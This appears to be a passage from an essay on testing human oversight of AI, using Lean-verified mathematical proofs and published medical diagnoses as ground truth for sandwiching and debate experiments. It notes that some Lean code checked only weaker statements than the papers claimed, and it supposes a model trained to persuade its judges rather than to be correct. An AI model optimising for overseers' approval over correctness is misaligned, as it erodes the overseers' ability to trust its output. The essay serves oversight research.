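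About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. If Omar's ten-page proof came with such code, he wouldn't have to decide whether the swap on page six was valid. He would only need to know that Lean had accepted a proof of the right statement.

That last condition still takes human judgment, as Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. The post gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, with the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept no proof of it, so this mistake would do little harm. A statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more dangerous, because Lean will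 accept its proof.

In OpenAI's October release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but readers might well have assumed it did.

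Checking the formal statement of a theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded.

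The manuscripts without Lean code depend on human readers for checking. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day of the release. A sign error had broken the argument in one, and the other two relied on the first paper's construction. Five weeks later, the blog post still listed three withdrawn papers.

This number includes only the errors that people have found and acted on. Nobody planted flaws in the manuscripts, so there is no detection rate from which to estimate how many errors readers missed. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". The checking of the unformalised papers has also begun but is not complete.

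### Diagnoses that doctors had already made

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, but the correct diagnosis often becomes known later. Medical journals publish hard cases with the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached, often after a biopsy or another decisive test. Researchers can hide that diagnosis, give the case to an AI system and to generalist physicians, and mark both sets of answers against it.

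A system could do far better on such cases than a generalist working alone, but doctors have already solved these cases, so its answers would not be beyond what medicine as a whole can work out. The design resembles sandwiching, with generalists below the model and the published diagnosis above it.

Researchers could test how well doctors can oversee the system by showing a generalist its diagnoses, letting the generalist order more tests, and counting how many of the wrong diagnoses and how many of the right ones the generalist rejects. Comparing the two scores would not measure this ability.

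In a clinic, doctors might not learn whether an AI system's diagnosis was right until months later, if at all. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and the recovery would look like evidence for it. Some errors also become apparent only after the treatment has harmed the patient.

### Testing oversight where nobody knew the answer

Sandwiching experiments assume that a layperson's ignorance is like an expert's ignorance of something nobody knows, and no such experiment can test this. These fields could help. When a model proves a conjecture that has been open for decades, no expert knew the proof beforehand, but Lean can still check whether it is correct.

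An experiment could give mathematicians a new manuscript without its Lean code and ask them to judge whether the proof is correct, some alone and others after a debate between two copies of the model. The researchers would then compare the verdicts with the formal check. The mathematicians would make real human errors, and they might be unable to follow an argument even with every line in view. Experiments that hide text from the judge or use a weak judge do not reproduce both of these conditions at a level above the best experts.

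The researchers would need wrong proofs as well as right ones, because if nearly all the manuscripts were correct, a judge who approved everything would appear highly accurate. The model's failed attempts on the other problems would be a good source of natural flaws. But a failed attempt may argue badly for a true theorem, and a formal proof found by another route would not reveal the flaw. Someone would have to formalise the manuscript's own argument or find the step that cannot be formalised.

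A second limit is that nobody has trained these models to persuade their judges. The mathematicians would see proofs written to be correct, which may be easier to judge than proofs from a model trained over many rounds to win human approval. An experimenter could create this pressure to persuade by training a model on the mathematicians' verdicts and using the formal check only for the final marking.

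Even then, the evidence that the method works would cover only questions whose answers can be checked. In mathematics, two sides can narrow a dispute to a single step that is either valid or not. In chess, they can play the position out. Two advisers who disagree about a ten-year research plan may never reach a step that settles their disagreement.
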